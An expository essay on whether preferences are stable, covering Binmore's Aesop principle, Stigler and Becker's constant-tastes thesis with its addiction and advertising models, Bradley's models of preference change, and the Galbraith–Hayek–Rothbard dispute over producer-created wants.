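# Are Preferences Stable? How an Agent's Goals and Its Options Shape Each Other

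## What decision theory takes as fixed

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, among the options open to them. Welfare economics judges policies and institutions by how well people fare under them. People in both fields usually take preferences as given and don't ask where they came from. A decision theorist asks which available option best serves the agent's preferences. A welfare economist uses preferences to build a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are for a person or a society. Critics in economics and philosophy object that the options people meet, choose and live with seem to change what they want, and that what they want affects which options they notice or create.

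A preference is an agent's ranking of one alternative over another. Many economists use the word as shorthand for behaviour, so "she prefers tea to coffee" means that she never picks coffee when tea is on offer. The philosophers David Strohmaier and Michael Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), instead treat a preference as a state of mind that guides choice. On their reading, we can ask whether a change in someone's habits reflects a change in what the person wants, and most of the dispute is about that question.

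Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the standard theory with a prospective student who is deciding whether to apply to a university. Her option set (the alternatives open to her at the time) consists of applying and not applying. She puts her chance of being accepted at 40 per cent. Each outcome has a utility, a number that represents how much she wants it. Getting in is worth 20 to her, making the effort to apply and being rejected is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0.

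| | University would accept her (probability 0.4) | University would reject her (probability 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 20 | −10 |
| Do not apply | 0 | 0 |

An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, and not applying has an expected utility of 0, so she should apply. With these utilities, that holds as long as her chance of acceptance is better than one in three.

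The calculation uses a list of options, a set of probabilities and a set of utilities. The student supplies each one separately, and the arithmetic combines them. It gives a definite answer only if all three stay fixed while she compares the options. If the 20 would become a 5 because a second university appeared on the list, or because she had enrolled, she would need a way to decide which number to use, and the table does not contain one.

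### Aesop's principle

In *Rational Decisions*, the economist Ken Binmore (2009) turns this requirement into an explicit rule. What a decision maker prefers, what she believes and what she judges to be feasible must not depend on one another. He calls the rule Aesop's principle, after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Binmore's decision maker, Pandora, has a set of feasible actions, and each action combined with a possible state of the world yields one consequence. Her preferences are over the consequences, and her beliefs are about the states.

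On Binmore's reading, the fox has let the limits on his actions influence a belief. Binmore also invents other mistakes the fox could make. If the fox concluded that chickens must be nearby because they taste better than grapes, he would be letting a preference influence his view of what is feasible. If he decided that he likes sour grapes best because the grapes within reach are probably sour, he would be letting a belief influence a preference.

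The independence assumption is the part of Binmore's principle that concerns preferences and options. Under this assumption, an agent's preferences do not depend on which options are available or on which one the agent takes. Binmore states the principle for a single decision, so applying it to how the option taken affects later preferences extends it over time.

Binmore himself raises an obvious objection to this principle. Pandora may prefer an ice cream to an umbrella until it starts to rain, and nobody would call her irrational for letting her preference depend on the weather. Binmore answers by restricting the principle to intrinsic preferences, the ones for which it no longer helps to ask why. Pandora likes shorter skirts this year because she likes to be in fashion, and she likes to be in fashion because she dislikes being laughed at. The chain of reasons ends at an intrinsic preference,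 which no relevant event could alter. The preferences earlier in the chain are instrumental and may change with circumstances. In the umbrella case, the modeller can restore independence by redescribing the consequences as states of mind, such as the one that goes with having an umbrella on a wet day and the one that goes with having it on a dry day. Pandora's ranking of these states of mind can stay the same whatever the weather.

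Critics complain that such redescription makes the theory true by definition. Binmore more or less accepts this, since he wants a framework that nobody can dispute. He acknowledges that the theory therefore cannot model people who change their intrinsic preferences by taking up behaviour that becomes a habit. He adds that those who appeal to rational decision theory routinely ignore this restriction.

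Strohmaier and Messerli discuss a different worry, raised by the philosopher Richard Bradley, who suspects that learning something new could change any of a person's preferences. People want health and wealth in most circumstances, but not where these would arouse murderous envy, and even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. If Bradley is right, Aesop's principle holds only for preferences that may well not exist.

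### Why theorists want independence

The principle is attractive partly because it rules out wishful thinking. An agent will plan badly by her own standards if her hopes influence what she counts as an option, or if her options influence what she hopes for. The principle also gives economists a simple way to explain behaviour. Constraints, such as a budget, determine what a person can choose, and preferences determine which of those options the person chooses. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), Carl Christian von Weizsäcker points out that this division lets an economist regard people as free and still predict what they will do.

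Von Weizsäcker thinks the deeper reason lies in welfare economics. Economists wanted to judge an economic system by the preferences of the people living in it, without bringing in anyone else's opinion of what is worth having. But if the system influences those preferences, he writes, the economist is like someone measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table. He had already used this image in a 2001 lecture, *Welfare Economics bei endogenen Präferenzen* ("welfare economics with endogenous preferences"). Endogenous preferences are partly produced by the arrangements they are used to judge.

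A person who has grown used to one basket of goods, A, may prefer it to another basket, B, but prefer B after growing used to B. If an economist asks which basket is better for this person, the answer depends on when they ask. Binmore raises the same difficulty when he insists that welfare economists should work with intrinsic preferences, because a reform that everyone favours would not help much if it then reversed everyone's preferences. Von Weizsäcker believes that economists kept to fixed preferences because they saw no other way to keep individuals' own judgements as the standard. He does not think the problem is hopeless, because preferences that change in a known way can still serve as a standard, just as a rod that changes length in a known way can still measure things.

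### Changed information and changed wants

Some changes of preference don't threaten the assumption. Strohmaier and Messerli describe someone who has to choose between two lottery tickets that another person holds, one in each hand. The chooser is indifferent at first, then learns that the ticket in the left hand is the winning one and immediately develops a strong preference for it. The chooser wanted a winning ticket all along. This is a derived preference change, which follows from new information alone while the person's underlying wants stay the same.

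Their contrasting case is a person who has always been outgoing and fond of company. A letter arrives with news that someone the person loved has died, and afterward the person no longer enjoys company. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that this case differs from the lottery tickets, even though the letter carried information. The news caused a change in a want that did not rest on any further want, without implying that parties are less worth attending. They call this a fundamental preference change. The test is therefore whether the new preference follows from older wants together with the new belief, not merely whether the person learned something.

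A preference is fundamental in their sense if none of the agent's other preferences support it. This is a weaker condition than being intrinsic in Binmore's sense, because a fundamental preference can still change, as the bereaved person's did. People also differ in which of their preferences are fundamental. One believer wants to obey God because she wants to do good and thinks God commands it, while another wants to do good because he wants to obey God. They rank acts the same way, but losing their faith would affect them differently.

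In the student's table, a derived change alters the probabilities and a fundamental change alters the utilities. Suppose she learns that the university accepts fewer people than she thought, and lowers her estimate of her chance from 0.4 to 0.2. The expected utility of applying falls to 4 − 8 = −4, so she stays at home. Suppose instead that she learns nothing, but her wish to study fades, so that a place is now worth 10 to her instead of 20. The expected utility of applying falls to 4 − 6 = −2, and she again stays at home. An observer who sees only that she did not apply cannot tell which change happened. That leaves room for the bold position George Stigler and Gary Becker took in 1977, that economists need never suppose that tastes have changed.

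### How options can affect preferences

Options can affect preferences by several routes, and people who argue about "changing preferences" often have different ones in mind.

Sometimes an option carries information. Suppose a buyer choosing between two flats prefers the one in the newer building. Within a week, four more flats in that building come up for sale. The buyer wants none of them, but begins to wonder what the owners know and switches to the older building. The extra options reversed the buyer's ranking of the original two by changing a belief about the newer building. The buyer still wants a sound home at a fair price, so only a derived preference has changed.

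In other cases the menu changes the ranking at the moment of choice, even though the agent learns nothing new about the goods. The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes a dinner guest who would like the last apple in the fruit basket but leaves it because taking it would be rude. Had there been two apples, she would have taken the one she declined. Similarly, if a person never takes the largest slice of cake, adding a larger slice lets them take the one they had to refuse before.

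Such behaviour breaks a standard rule of consistent choice: whatever a person picks from a large menu, she should also pick from any smaller menu that still contains it. The rule matters because, by a simple theorem, a person who picks exactly one thing from every menu obeys it if and only if some fixed ranking of the alternatives would produce all her choices. No fixed ranking of "this apple" and "nothing" will produce the guest's choices, yet she is not confused. Sen concluded that the idea of judging choices consistent or inconsistent without considering the person's objectives, values or norms is "essentially confused".

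Defenders of the standard theory can reply with Binmore's device for umbrellas. If they describe the options as "take the last apple" and "take an apple and leave one", the guest never faced the same pair twice, so her choices don't conflict. The reply works, but it concedes a good deal to Sen. Somebody has to decide that being the last apple is a relevant feature and that being the apple on the left is not, and this requires knowing the guest's manners as well as her choices. Redescription can also be taken too far, because if every option's description includes the whole menu, no pattern of choice can break the rule.

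In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen added that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads her to the most comfortable chair, but still not want to be seen heading for it herself. In all these cases, the guest's underlying wants, for comfort or an apple and for good manners, can stay the same.

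Third, the option a person takes alters what they prefer later. Suppose someone who has always drunk tea with sugar gives up the sugar on a dentist's advice. For some weeks every cup is disappointing, but by the summer sweet tea tastes cloying, and the drinker would turn it down even if the dentist relented. The example of the two baskets, A and B, has the same pattern, and Binmore says his theory cannot model such cases. The student may be in the same position. Her table gives getting in a single value, the 20 she assigns today, but three years at the university may change her view of what those years were worth. It is debatable whether the tea drinker acquired a new want or only discovered something about tea.

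Preferences can also adjust to what is out of reach. A couple who cannot afford to live by the sea gradually come to find seaside towns dreary, though they have never tried living in one or heard anything new about them. Binmore's fox ended up with a false belief about the grapes, but this couple may just have a weaker desire, without any false beliefs. The preface to the 2016 edition of Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* attributes such shifts to a drive that works without a person's awareness, and contrasts them with the deliberate efforts of Stoics and Buddhists to want what they have.

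Goals can also shape options. In the standard model, the agent starts with a complete list of alternatives and neither discovers nor invents any. In practice, people have to search for their options, and they search for what they care about. Suppose two people with the same qualifications lose their jobs in the same town. One has long wanted to work outdoors, and the other wants above all to earn more. They read different advertisements and telephone different friends, and after a month they have different options. These more general and lasting concerns, which make up a person's value system, have affected the options before anyone could draw up a table of utilities. Binmore leaves room for this step when he remarks that Pandora has to formulate her decision problem for herself. Neither job-seeker has repeated the fox's mistake about the chickens, since every job on both lists is real.

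## The view that tastes are constant and only prices and knowledge change

The more good music people hear, the more of it they tend to want. The economist Alfred Marshall attributed this to a change in the listener's character and tastes. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that the listener's tastes do not change and that the effective price of music falls for her.

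Stigler and Becker's Latin title means that there is no disputing about tastes. They meant that nobody argues over tastes for the same reason that nobody argues over the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Most people instead hear the phrase as advice to drop an argument once it comes down to taste. Stigler and Becker claimed that tastes do not change capriciously over time or differ much between people. They complained that an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste has given up and left the problem to psychologists. They wanted economists to keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes, however subtle. They conceded that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and proposed to judge it by whether it gave more useful results than its rival.

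### What people have tastes for

People often want goods for what they can do with them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Stigler and Becker call the things people ultimately want "commodities". A household produces commodities by combining goods it buys with its own time and skill. In their view, the household's tastes for commodities are fixed, and its demand for goods follows from those tastes.

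Households produce commodities such as warmth for themselves, so these have no market price. A commodity's shadow price is what the household gives up to produce one more unit. Suppose an evening's warmth takes $3 of wood and half an hour's work from a woman who could earn $10 an hour. The shadow price is $3 + $5 = $8. If she learns to lay the fire in six minutes, it falls to $3 + $1 = $4. She will probably light more fires and buy more wood, although wood costs the same as before and she likes warmth no better. Someone who saw only her wood purchases might wrongly conclude that her tastes had changed.

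### Music and heroin

The music lover is in much the same position. In Stigler and Becker's model, her utility depends on two commodities, music appreciation (M) and everything else (Z), and the function U(M, Z) never changes. The appreciation she gets at age j depends on the time she spends listening and on her consumption capital, which is their term for skill and experience that make later consumption more or less rewarding:

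M_j = M(t_j, S_j)

S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j)

Here t is listening time, S is her stock of music capital and E is her education. More capital makes each hour of listening more productive, and she builds up capital by listening. An addiction is beneficial if all past consumption of the commodity adds to the present stock, and harmful if it reduces the stock. Stigler and Becker mean only this by "harmful". They don't imply that the addict hurts anyone else or is unwise.

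The shadow price of appreciation at age j is then

π_j = w/MP_j − A_j

where w is her hourly wage, MP is the extra appreciation she gets from one more hour, and A is the value of the listening time that today's music will save her in later years. A is positive for music and shrinks towards zero near the end of life, when there are few years left in which to use the capital.

If we leave A out and value her time at 20 an hour, a unit of appreciation costs her 20 as a novice, when she gets one unit from an hour of listening. After some years she gets two units from an hour, so a unit costs 10. If her demand for appreciation is 800 divided by the square of its price, she goes from 2 units to 8 and from two hours of listening to four, though her demand curve hasn't moved. If her demand responded less to price, she could end up with more appreciation from fewer hours.

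For heroin the effects are reversed. Stigler and Becker suppose that the user takes the drug to produce a commodity they call euphoria. Each episode reduces the user's "euphoric capital", so later doses produce less. Say a dose costs 10 and produces one unit of euphoria at first, but only a quarter of a unit after long use. If we ignore how present use weakens future doses, the shadow price of euphoria rises from 10 to 40. Suppose also that demand is inelastic, so that quadrupling the price only halves the quantity, from 8 units to 4. The user now needs 16 doses to produce 4 units, twice as many as it used to take to produce 8.

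In Stigler and Becker's model, addicts' use grows because their demand is inelastic in the first place. This reverses the common view that addicts respond little to price because they are addicted. Stigler and Becker inferred that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will mostly take money from addicts without reducing their use by much, whereas a tax on a beneficially addictive good will mostly reduce consumption. They also inferred that a user who correctly foresaw the consequences of taking heroin, and took it anyway, would be worse off if somebody stopped her.

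Stigler and Becker treated custom and fashion in the same way. Older people keep their habits when the world changes because their skills suit the old conditions and they have few years left to profit from new skills, so young people can adapt faster without having different tastes. People who follow fashion are producing social distinction, which is scarce. When their neighbours spend more on it, they have to spend more to keep up. Stigler and Becker therefore expected people in rich countries to follow fashion more closely than people in poor ones, even if their tastes were the same.

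### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned the heroin model into a general theory. Their consumer gets utility u(y, c, S) from an ordinary good y, an addictive good c and the stock S left by past consumption of c. The stock grows by the amount of c she consumes and decays at rate δ. She knows all this, discounts the future at rate σ, and plans her whole life to get the most utility from it.

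Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. It isn't enough that past consumption makes the next cigarette more attractive, because a bigger stock also does more damage, and a person who looks ahead takes that into account. Near a steady level of consumption, the condition is

(σ + 2δ) × a > b

where a measures how much the stock raises the value of one more unit of c, and b measures how quickly the stock's own effect on her welfare and earnings worsens as it grows. Take a = 1, b = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. For a patient person with σ = 0.05, the left side is 0.25 and the condition fails. For someone with σ = 0.4 it is 0.6, and she is potentially addicted. Becker and Murphy accordingly expect drug addicts and alcoholics to be people who care less about the future.

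When the effect of past consumption is strong enough, a steady level of consumption can be unstable. Suppose a smoker's stock of past consumption, S, shrinks by a tenth each period, and she smokes 0.3 × S − 10. At a stock of 50 she smokes 5, which exactly replaces what is lost. At 60 she smokes 8 and the stock loses only 6, so it grows and she smokes more. At 40 she smokes 2 and the stock loses 4, so she moves towards quitting. Few people will stay near 50, which fits the observation that most people either smoke a good deal or don't smoke at all. This instability also means that a temporary shock can have a permanent effect. Becker and Murphy mention soldiers who took up drugs under the stress of the Vietnam war, most of whom stopped after they came home, though many did not.

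With still stronger effects, the planned level of consumption jumps at a critical stock, and anyone who decides to quit does so all at once. This is how Becker and Murphy explain "cold turkey" without assuming a weak will. They compare smokers who say they want to stop but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, neither group has yet found a way to make the change whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

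One test of the theory is whether news that cigarettes will cost more next year reduces smoking this year. It should if smokers look ahead, because a habit is worth less to someone who expects to pay more for it. Smokers who ignore the future would not cut back until the price rose. Becker and Murphy also cited an estimate that cigarette consumption per head in the United States had fallen by 34 per cent eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. They took this as proof that most smokers were not myopic.

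In getting these results, Becker and Murphy kept the original claim that each person's tastes are constant over time but weakened the claim that everyone has the same tastes. Stigler and Becker had said in a footnote that consistently stable preferences imply no discounting of the future. In the 1988 model, people discount the future at different rates, and the same good may be addictive for one person and not for another because it affects their utility differently.

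### Advertising

Advertising looks like the plainest case of a business changing what people want, and John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that creating wants was its central function. Stigler and Becker replied that an advertisement changes what buyers know or believe. Their simplest version is

Z = g(A)x

where x is the amount of the good a household buys, A is the advertising that reaches it, and g is the amount of the commodity Z that the household believes it gets from each unit of the good. The shadow price of the commodity is the price of the good divided by g.

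Suppose the good costs 10 and advertising raises g from 1 to 1.25. The shadow price then falls from 10 to 8. The effect on sales depends on how the household's demand for the commodity responds.

| Demand for the commodity | Commodity wanted at a shadow price of 10 | Purchases of the good when g = 1 | Commodity wanted at a shadow price of 8 | Purchases of the good when g = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
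| 1600 divided by the price squared | 16 | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| 160 divided by the price | 16 | 16 | 20 | 16 |

In the upper row, the campaign raises purchases of the good by a quarter without changing tastes. In the lower row, the household wants more of the commodity, but each unit of the good now seems to provide more of it, so purchases don't change. If demand were even less responsive, a persuasive campaign would reduce purchases.

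Stigler and Becker also concluded that, other things equal, stronger competition in the commodity gives a firm more reason to advertise, whereas textbook firms in perfectly competitive markets have no reason to do so. In their model, a firm may be the only maker of a certain brooch and yet compete with the makers of furs and large cars to supply social prestige. If competition holds the price of prestige at 10 a unit, advertising that raises g to 1.25 lets the firm charge 12.50 for the brooch.

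This account fits advertisements that inform or misinform people, but it fits less well when a campaign for jeans or cola tells them hardly anything. In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, Becker and Murphy (1993) therefore treated the advertisement as something people consume, and as a complement to the product. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, a plain-language account of the argument, Murphy compares the pair to films and popcorn, because having one makes people want the other. On this view, an advertisement can make people want a product more without changing their tastes, just as going to the cinema can make them want popcorn.

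An advertisement of this kind can make people worse off and still sell the product. Suppose a pair of shoes costs 50 and is worth 40 to someone who has never seen the advertisement. She doesn't buy them, and her net utility is 0. The advertisement makes her feel shabby, which lowers her utility by 20, but it also raises the worth of the shoes to 60, because they now relieve the feeling. If she buys them, her net utility is −20 + 60 − 50 = −10, and if she doesn't, it is −20. So she buys them, and is worse off than if she had never seen the advertisement. Her ranking of the four combinations of advertisement and shoes was the same throughout. Becker thought that many television advertisements work like this, and that broadcasters provide programmes to compensate viewers for watching the advertisements.

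Becker and Murphy keep the ranking fixed by redescribing the options, as Binmore did with umbrellas. As the smoker's stock of past smoking builds up, she goes from preferring the money to preferring the cigarette, and most people would call that a change of preference. But if the options are whole lives, with all their cigarettes and consequences, her ranking of them has not changed.

### Whether any behaviour could count against the view

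If economists may always add an unseen commodity or redescribe an option, it is hard to see what evidence could refute constant tastes. The editor of the *American Economic Review* raised this objection before the paper was published, in an April 1976 letter to Stigler and Becker that Freedman (2016) quotes in a chapter also titled *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. The editor liked the section on advertising best, but thought that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to generate any falsifiable hypotheses. He or the referee also jokingly suggested the subtitle, "There's no arguing over differences in the household production functions." Stigler and Becker had asked economists not to explain behaviour by unexplained differences in taste, but explaining it by unexplained differences in people's ability to turn records into musical appreciation is not much better. A writer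 for Mises Daily later complained that they had defined changes of taste out of existence by appealing to constant tastes that nobody ever sees.

The objection also has a mathematical form. In *Prices versus preferences* (2015), Adams, Blundell and colleagues compared a consumer whose tastes change with one whose tastes are fixed but who faces shadow prices. Suppose cigarettes cost 10 a packet and a smoker comes to like them less, so that she would now pay 3 less for each packet. With a suitable adjustment to her budget, she will buy exactly what someone with her old tastes would buy at a shadow price of 13. Adams and colleagues call the extra 3 a "taste tax". Any series of purchases generated by changing tastes can therefore also come from fixed tastes and suitable shadow prices. They connect this result with Hal Varian's 1988 proof that the standard economic model has almost no empirical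 content if even one price is unobserved.

Adams and colleagues also showed that, as long as the amount of one good varies from period to period, changes in the taste for that good alone can account for any finite record of prices and purchases. This is a problem for both sides, because explaining all changes in behaviour by taste is as unconstrained as explaining them all by prices and knowledge.

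Donaldson and Selden (1981), in *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes*, give an example in which a person's tastes change but her purchases don't reveal it. For instance, she might have 100 to spend over three years and plan to spend 40, 30 and 30. After the first year her tastes shift towards the present, and she divides the remaining 60 into 40 and 20. An observer sees her spend 40, 40 and 20, as would a person with fixed tastes who had wanted that division from the start. With the kind of utility function that Donaldson and Selden use, the two would spend identically whatever the prices and the total. They concluded that nobody can confirm or refute a change of taste from demand alone without first restricting the kinds of preference that people may have. Asking her about her plans at the beginning would have revealed the difference, but those who regard preferences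 as shorthand for behaviour, rather than as states of mind, rule out that evidence.

Purchase data can contradict a stricter version of the thesis, in which only market prices and total spending explain what people buy. If preferences are stable, someone who buys basket P when she could have afforded basket Q should not, at another time, buy Q when she could have afforded P. In *Accounting for Changes in Tastes* (1987), Chalfant and Alston applied this rule, along with a version for longer chains of baskets, to the decline of beef. Many people in the meat industry believed that health worries had turned consumers against red meat. Using annual American figures from 1947 to 1978 and quarterly Australian figures from 1962 to 1984, Chalfant and Alston found that relative prices and spending could account for the changes. Beef had become more expensive and chicken cheaper. Pork consumption, which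 health worries should also have affected, held roughly steady in the United States and rose in Australia.

This supports Stigler and Becker, but less strongly than it appears to. Chalfant and Alston point out that the rule is hard to break when people get steadily richer. In most years a household can afford everything it bought in earlier years but could not have afforded its present basket then, so the two choices never conflict. Tastes could therefore change a good deal without breaking the rule. For food more generally, Logan and Rhode (2008) found that current prices and incomes leave a significant part of the variation in demand unexplained. They suggest that tastes are the lasting result of choices made long ago at the prices of that time. Stigler and Becker could accept this by calling that lasting result consumption capital, which again shows how many findings the concept can accommodate.

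The decline of smoking, which Becker and Murphy used as evidence, can also be read both ways. Adams and colleagues studied British tobacco consumption because they thought greater awareness of the health risks had changed people's tastes, and they found a larger shift away from tobacco among more educated groups. Becker and Murphy would say that smokers had learned something about the full price of a cigarette. If the smokers had always wanted to stay healthy and only learned what cigarettes do, this was a derived preference change, and the two teams are describing the same event in different terms.

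### Bradley's three models

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, the philosopher Bradley (2009) compares three models, each holding less constant than the one before. To see the difference, suppose the prospective student from the previous section has sat an exam but doesn't yet have her result. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it went well. If it did, the university will accept her with probability 0.6, and if it went badly, with probability 0.1. Her overall chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4, as before.

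| Model | What may change | What happens to the student | Expected utility of applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | She learns that the exam went badly, so her chance is 0.1 | −7 |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | She loses confidence and now gives the exam only a 0.2 chance of having gone well, so her chance of a place is 0.2 | −4 |
| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | Her chance stays at 0.4, but a place is now worth 10 to her instead of 20 | −2 |

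In the classical model, a student learns a definite fact and works out its consequences using beliefs she already had. The Jeffrey model, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also covers changes in confidence that she can't trace to any definite fact, such as a loss of confidence after a bad night spent thinking about the exam. Neither model changes her fundamental desires, so a defender of constant tastes can use both. Only generalised conditioning allows for a student who still expects to get in but no longer much wants to.

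Bradley doubts that the more economical models can handle every case without forced explanations. A theorist who insists on constant tastes may have to invent changes of belief to fit the case, and Bradley thinks these may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence. An earlier article, *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007), treated changing a preference as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, which goes beyond combining fixed desires with new facts.

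Generalised conditioning gives the student a consistent way to adjust her other preferences once some have changed, but it doesn't explain why a place lost half its value. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff criticises Bradley's approach as unrealistic and as neglecting an important way preferences change. A theorist who uses this approach to explain behaviour still needs to explain where the new desires came from, or Stigler and Becker's 1977 complaint applies.

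### An available model and a true one

Strohmaier and Messerli accept that economists can build stable-taste models of addiction and fashion, but deny that this is a reason to believe the models. Many incompatible models will fit the same behaviour, so theorists need other grounds for choosing among them, such as what they know about causes. Heroin, for example, disrupts the nervous system. If preferences are states of mind that depend on the nervous system, it would be surprising if the drug changed a user's ability to produce euphoria but left every fundamental preference untouched. Brain damage, lack of sleep, and healthy changes such as growing up or pregnancy raise the same difficulty. A defender of constant tastes would have to explain why these causes don't change preferences as they seem to, and Stigler and Becker offer no such explanation.

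Strohmaier and Messerli also question whether the stable model is really simpler. The list of tastes stays short, but the economist has to add euphoria, a stock of euphoric capital and an inelastic demand. If preferences are real states of mind, the person must also have beliefs and preferences about all the model's finely divided alternatives, which seems like a lot for anyone's mind to hold.

Stigler and Becker could reply that they were asking economists to compare approaches by their results, not describing the mind. On its own, "tastes changed" rules nothing out. An economist who can't use that explanation has to find something that can be checked, such as the opportunity cost of time or the price that smokers expect next year. Strohmaier and Messerli partly agree, warning that anyone too ready to believe in changing tastes might never have thought to explain fashion by social distinction.

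Assuming that tastes are constant is hard to fault as a rule for doing research. Its successful predictions give less support to the claim that tastes are in fact constant, because they mostly depend on other assumptions. For example, if a smoker cuts down when she hears that cigarettes will cost more next year, her behaviour is evidence against the view that smokers ignore the future. But she would also cut down if she knew that each cigarette would strengthen a new want and did not look forward to paying to satisfy it. Her foresight doesn't show that her tastes are constant, because she can foresee a change in them.

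The question also matters to economists who use preferences for more than prediction. Tyler Cowen, who had criticised Stigler and Becker's thesis in 1989, notes in *The scope and limits of preference sovereignity* (1993) that economists define the gains from trade relative to fixed preferences. Constant tastes are not enough to measure those gains in Stigler and Becker's advertising model, because the tastes are for a commodity that only the household can observe, and g rises whether the household's new belief is correct or not. In the earlier example, the household went from 16 units of the good to 20. If the demand curve measures what the commodity is worth to the household, the household gains about 40 from a true advertisement and loses about 2 from a false one, since the four extra units then cost 40 and are worth about 38. The seller takes 200 either way, so an economist could not tell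 from sales figures alone which had happened.

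## The view that producers create the wants they satisfy

In *The Affluent Society*, first published in 1958, Galbraith (1998) called creating wants the central function of advertising. He was attacking a belief he thought economists at the time held, that every increase in output was a gain, whatever the goods were and however much their buyers already had.

This belief seems to contradict another principle economists held, that the more of a good people have, the less they gain from another unit. Extra bread matters much less in a rich country than in a hungry one. Since people buy the most important things first, whatever they buy after bread should matter less too. Galbraith says economists avoided this conclusion by refusing to compare a person's satisfactions at different times. A man's first rise in income pays for a roof that no longer leaks, and a later one pays for cable television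 and eccentric loafers. Economists reasoned that he has changed in the meantime, so nobody can prove that the loafers satisfy him less than the roof did.

Galbraith thought this defied common sense, but he admitted that he couldn't refute it. He argued instead from the origin of the wants:

1. Economists defend more production on the ground that it satisfies people's wants.
2. In an affluent society, production itself creates many of the wants that it satisfies.
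3. Satisfying a want does not justify production if that same production created the want.
4. Therefore, for these goods, the fact that people want them cannot show that more production is urgent.

Galbraith illustrates the third premise with a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. It makes sense to find him the goods, however odd they are. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and if his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith objects to counting the satisfaction of wants as an achievement when the effort to satisfy them also created them, though he doesn't object to wants just because their origins are bizarre or frivolous.

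Galbraith used the term "dependence effect" for the way wants depend on the process that satisfies them. One channel is emulation, which nobody has to intend, as when a family buys a new car and the neighbours begin to want one. Galbraith cites Keynes, who thought the need to feel superior to others might be insatiable, because the standard rises with everyone's consumption. The other channel is advertising and salesmanship, which producers pay for. Galbraith put total advertising expenditure in 1987 at about $110 billion, though he noted that not all of it went on creating wants. He also thought advertisers' success showed how little the wants mattered, since nobody has to tell a hungry man to eat.

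Galbraith cautiously concludes that economists can no longer assume that people are better off at a higher level of production, because their welfare "may be the same". He also makes the bolder claim that nobody would want certain goods if producers hadn't contrived the demand for them, so the utility of those goods apart from the contrivance is zero. He thinks this is true of a substantial part of what is produced, but not all of it.

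### Hayek on learned wants

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that people would not want most goods if nobody produced them. Apart from food, shelter and sex, he wrote, people learn to want things by seeing others enjoy them. Nobody felt a need for literature before it existed. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him, and schools try to give children such tastes, sometimes with the help of professional writers. But if goods had little value whenever their production created the demand for them, he argued, literature and music would have little value too.

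Hayek denies premise 3, which says that satisfying a want cannot justify the production that created it. His example of novels seriously weakens Galbraith's bold conclusion. Galbraith can't reply that he objects only to wants that production creates, because writers and publishers do create the wants they satisfy. He would have to accept that novels have zero utility without contrivance, or explain why novels are different.

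The cautious conclusion is easier to defend. Hayek plainly thinks novels are worth having, but he appeals to his readers' opinion of literature as well as to the fact that people buy it. An economist who does the same no longer treats consumers' wants as the only justification for production, which is much of what Galbraith asked for.

Someone who thinks it is good for people to acquire new wants and satisfy them could defend Hayek without passing judgement on literature. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls this view the proactive version of the theory that people's lives go well when they get what they want. On the reactive version, people benefit only when they satisfy wants they already have. Brian Barry compared this disagreement to one about population, in which some people favour making existing people happy but are neutral about creating new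 happy people.

Suppose a household wants ten things and has eight of them. Producers then introduce four new products, persuade the household to want them, and sell it all four. The household now wants fourteen things and has twelve, but still lacks the same two. It has gained four satisfied wants on the proactive version and nothing on the reactive version, so Premise 3 is easy to accept on the reactive version and hard to accept on the proactive one. Dietz argues that the reactive version is difficult to state in general terms, and that each way of doing so has significant drawbacks.

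Hayek also questioned how much power producers have. He noticed that Galbraith described wants as "dependent on" production or as its "fruits", but avoided saying outright that producers determine them. Every firm tries to influence consumers, but so do its rivals, and consumers also learn from friends and neighbours. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what people will want.

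This limits premise 2 but doesn't refute it. Two car makers' advertising campaigns may cancel out, so that neither firm takes customers from the other, and still leave everyone wanting a newer car. The car industry has then created a want that it goes on to satisfy, even though neither firm has determined what anyone wants. Hayek accepted that producers' joint efforts help shape tastes in this way, so he and Galbraith differ here mainly about the size of the effect.

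When discussing emulation, Hayek recalled Europeans who went short of food to look respectable. Their effort may have been misguided, he wrote, but it did not show that they had more income than they could use wisely. People who spend money to impress their neighbours may still have important needs that more production would meet.

### Rothbard on adopting values

The economist Murray Rothbard denied premise 2. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, he argues that advertisers can try to persuade people but cannot create their wants, because each person has to adopt the values he acts on. Rothbard asks how Galbraith managed to resist advertisements and write a book denouncing them if advertisements determined what people want.

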